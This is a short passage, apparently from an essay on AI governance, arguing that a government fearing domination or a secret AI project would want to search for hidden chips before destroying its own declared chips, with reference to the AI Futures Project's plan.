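Relative size matters more to someone who fears that one country will dominate the others, or who expects well-equipped, monitored projects to help defend against a secret one. The AI Futures Project's plan depends partly on this. A government that shared both fears would want to search for hidden chips before destroying its own, because with each declared chip it gave up, any chips the search had missed would make up a larger share of the total.
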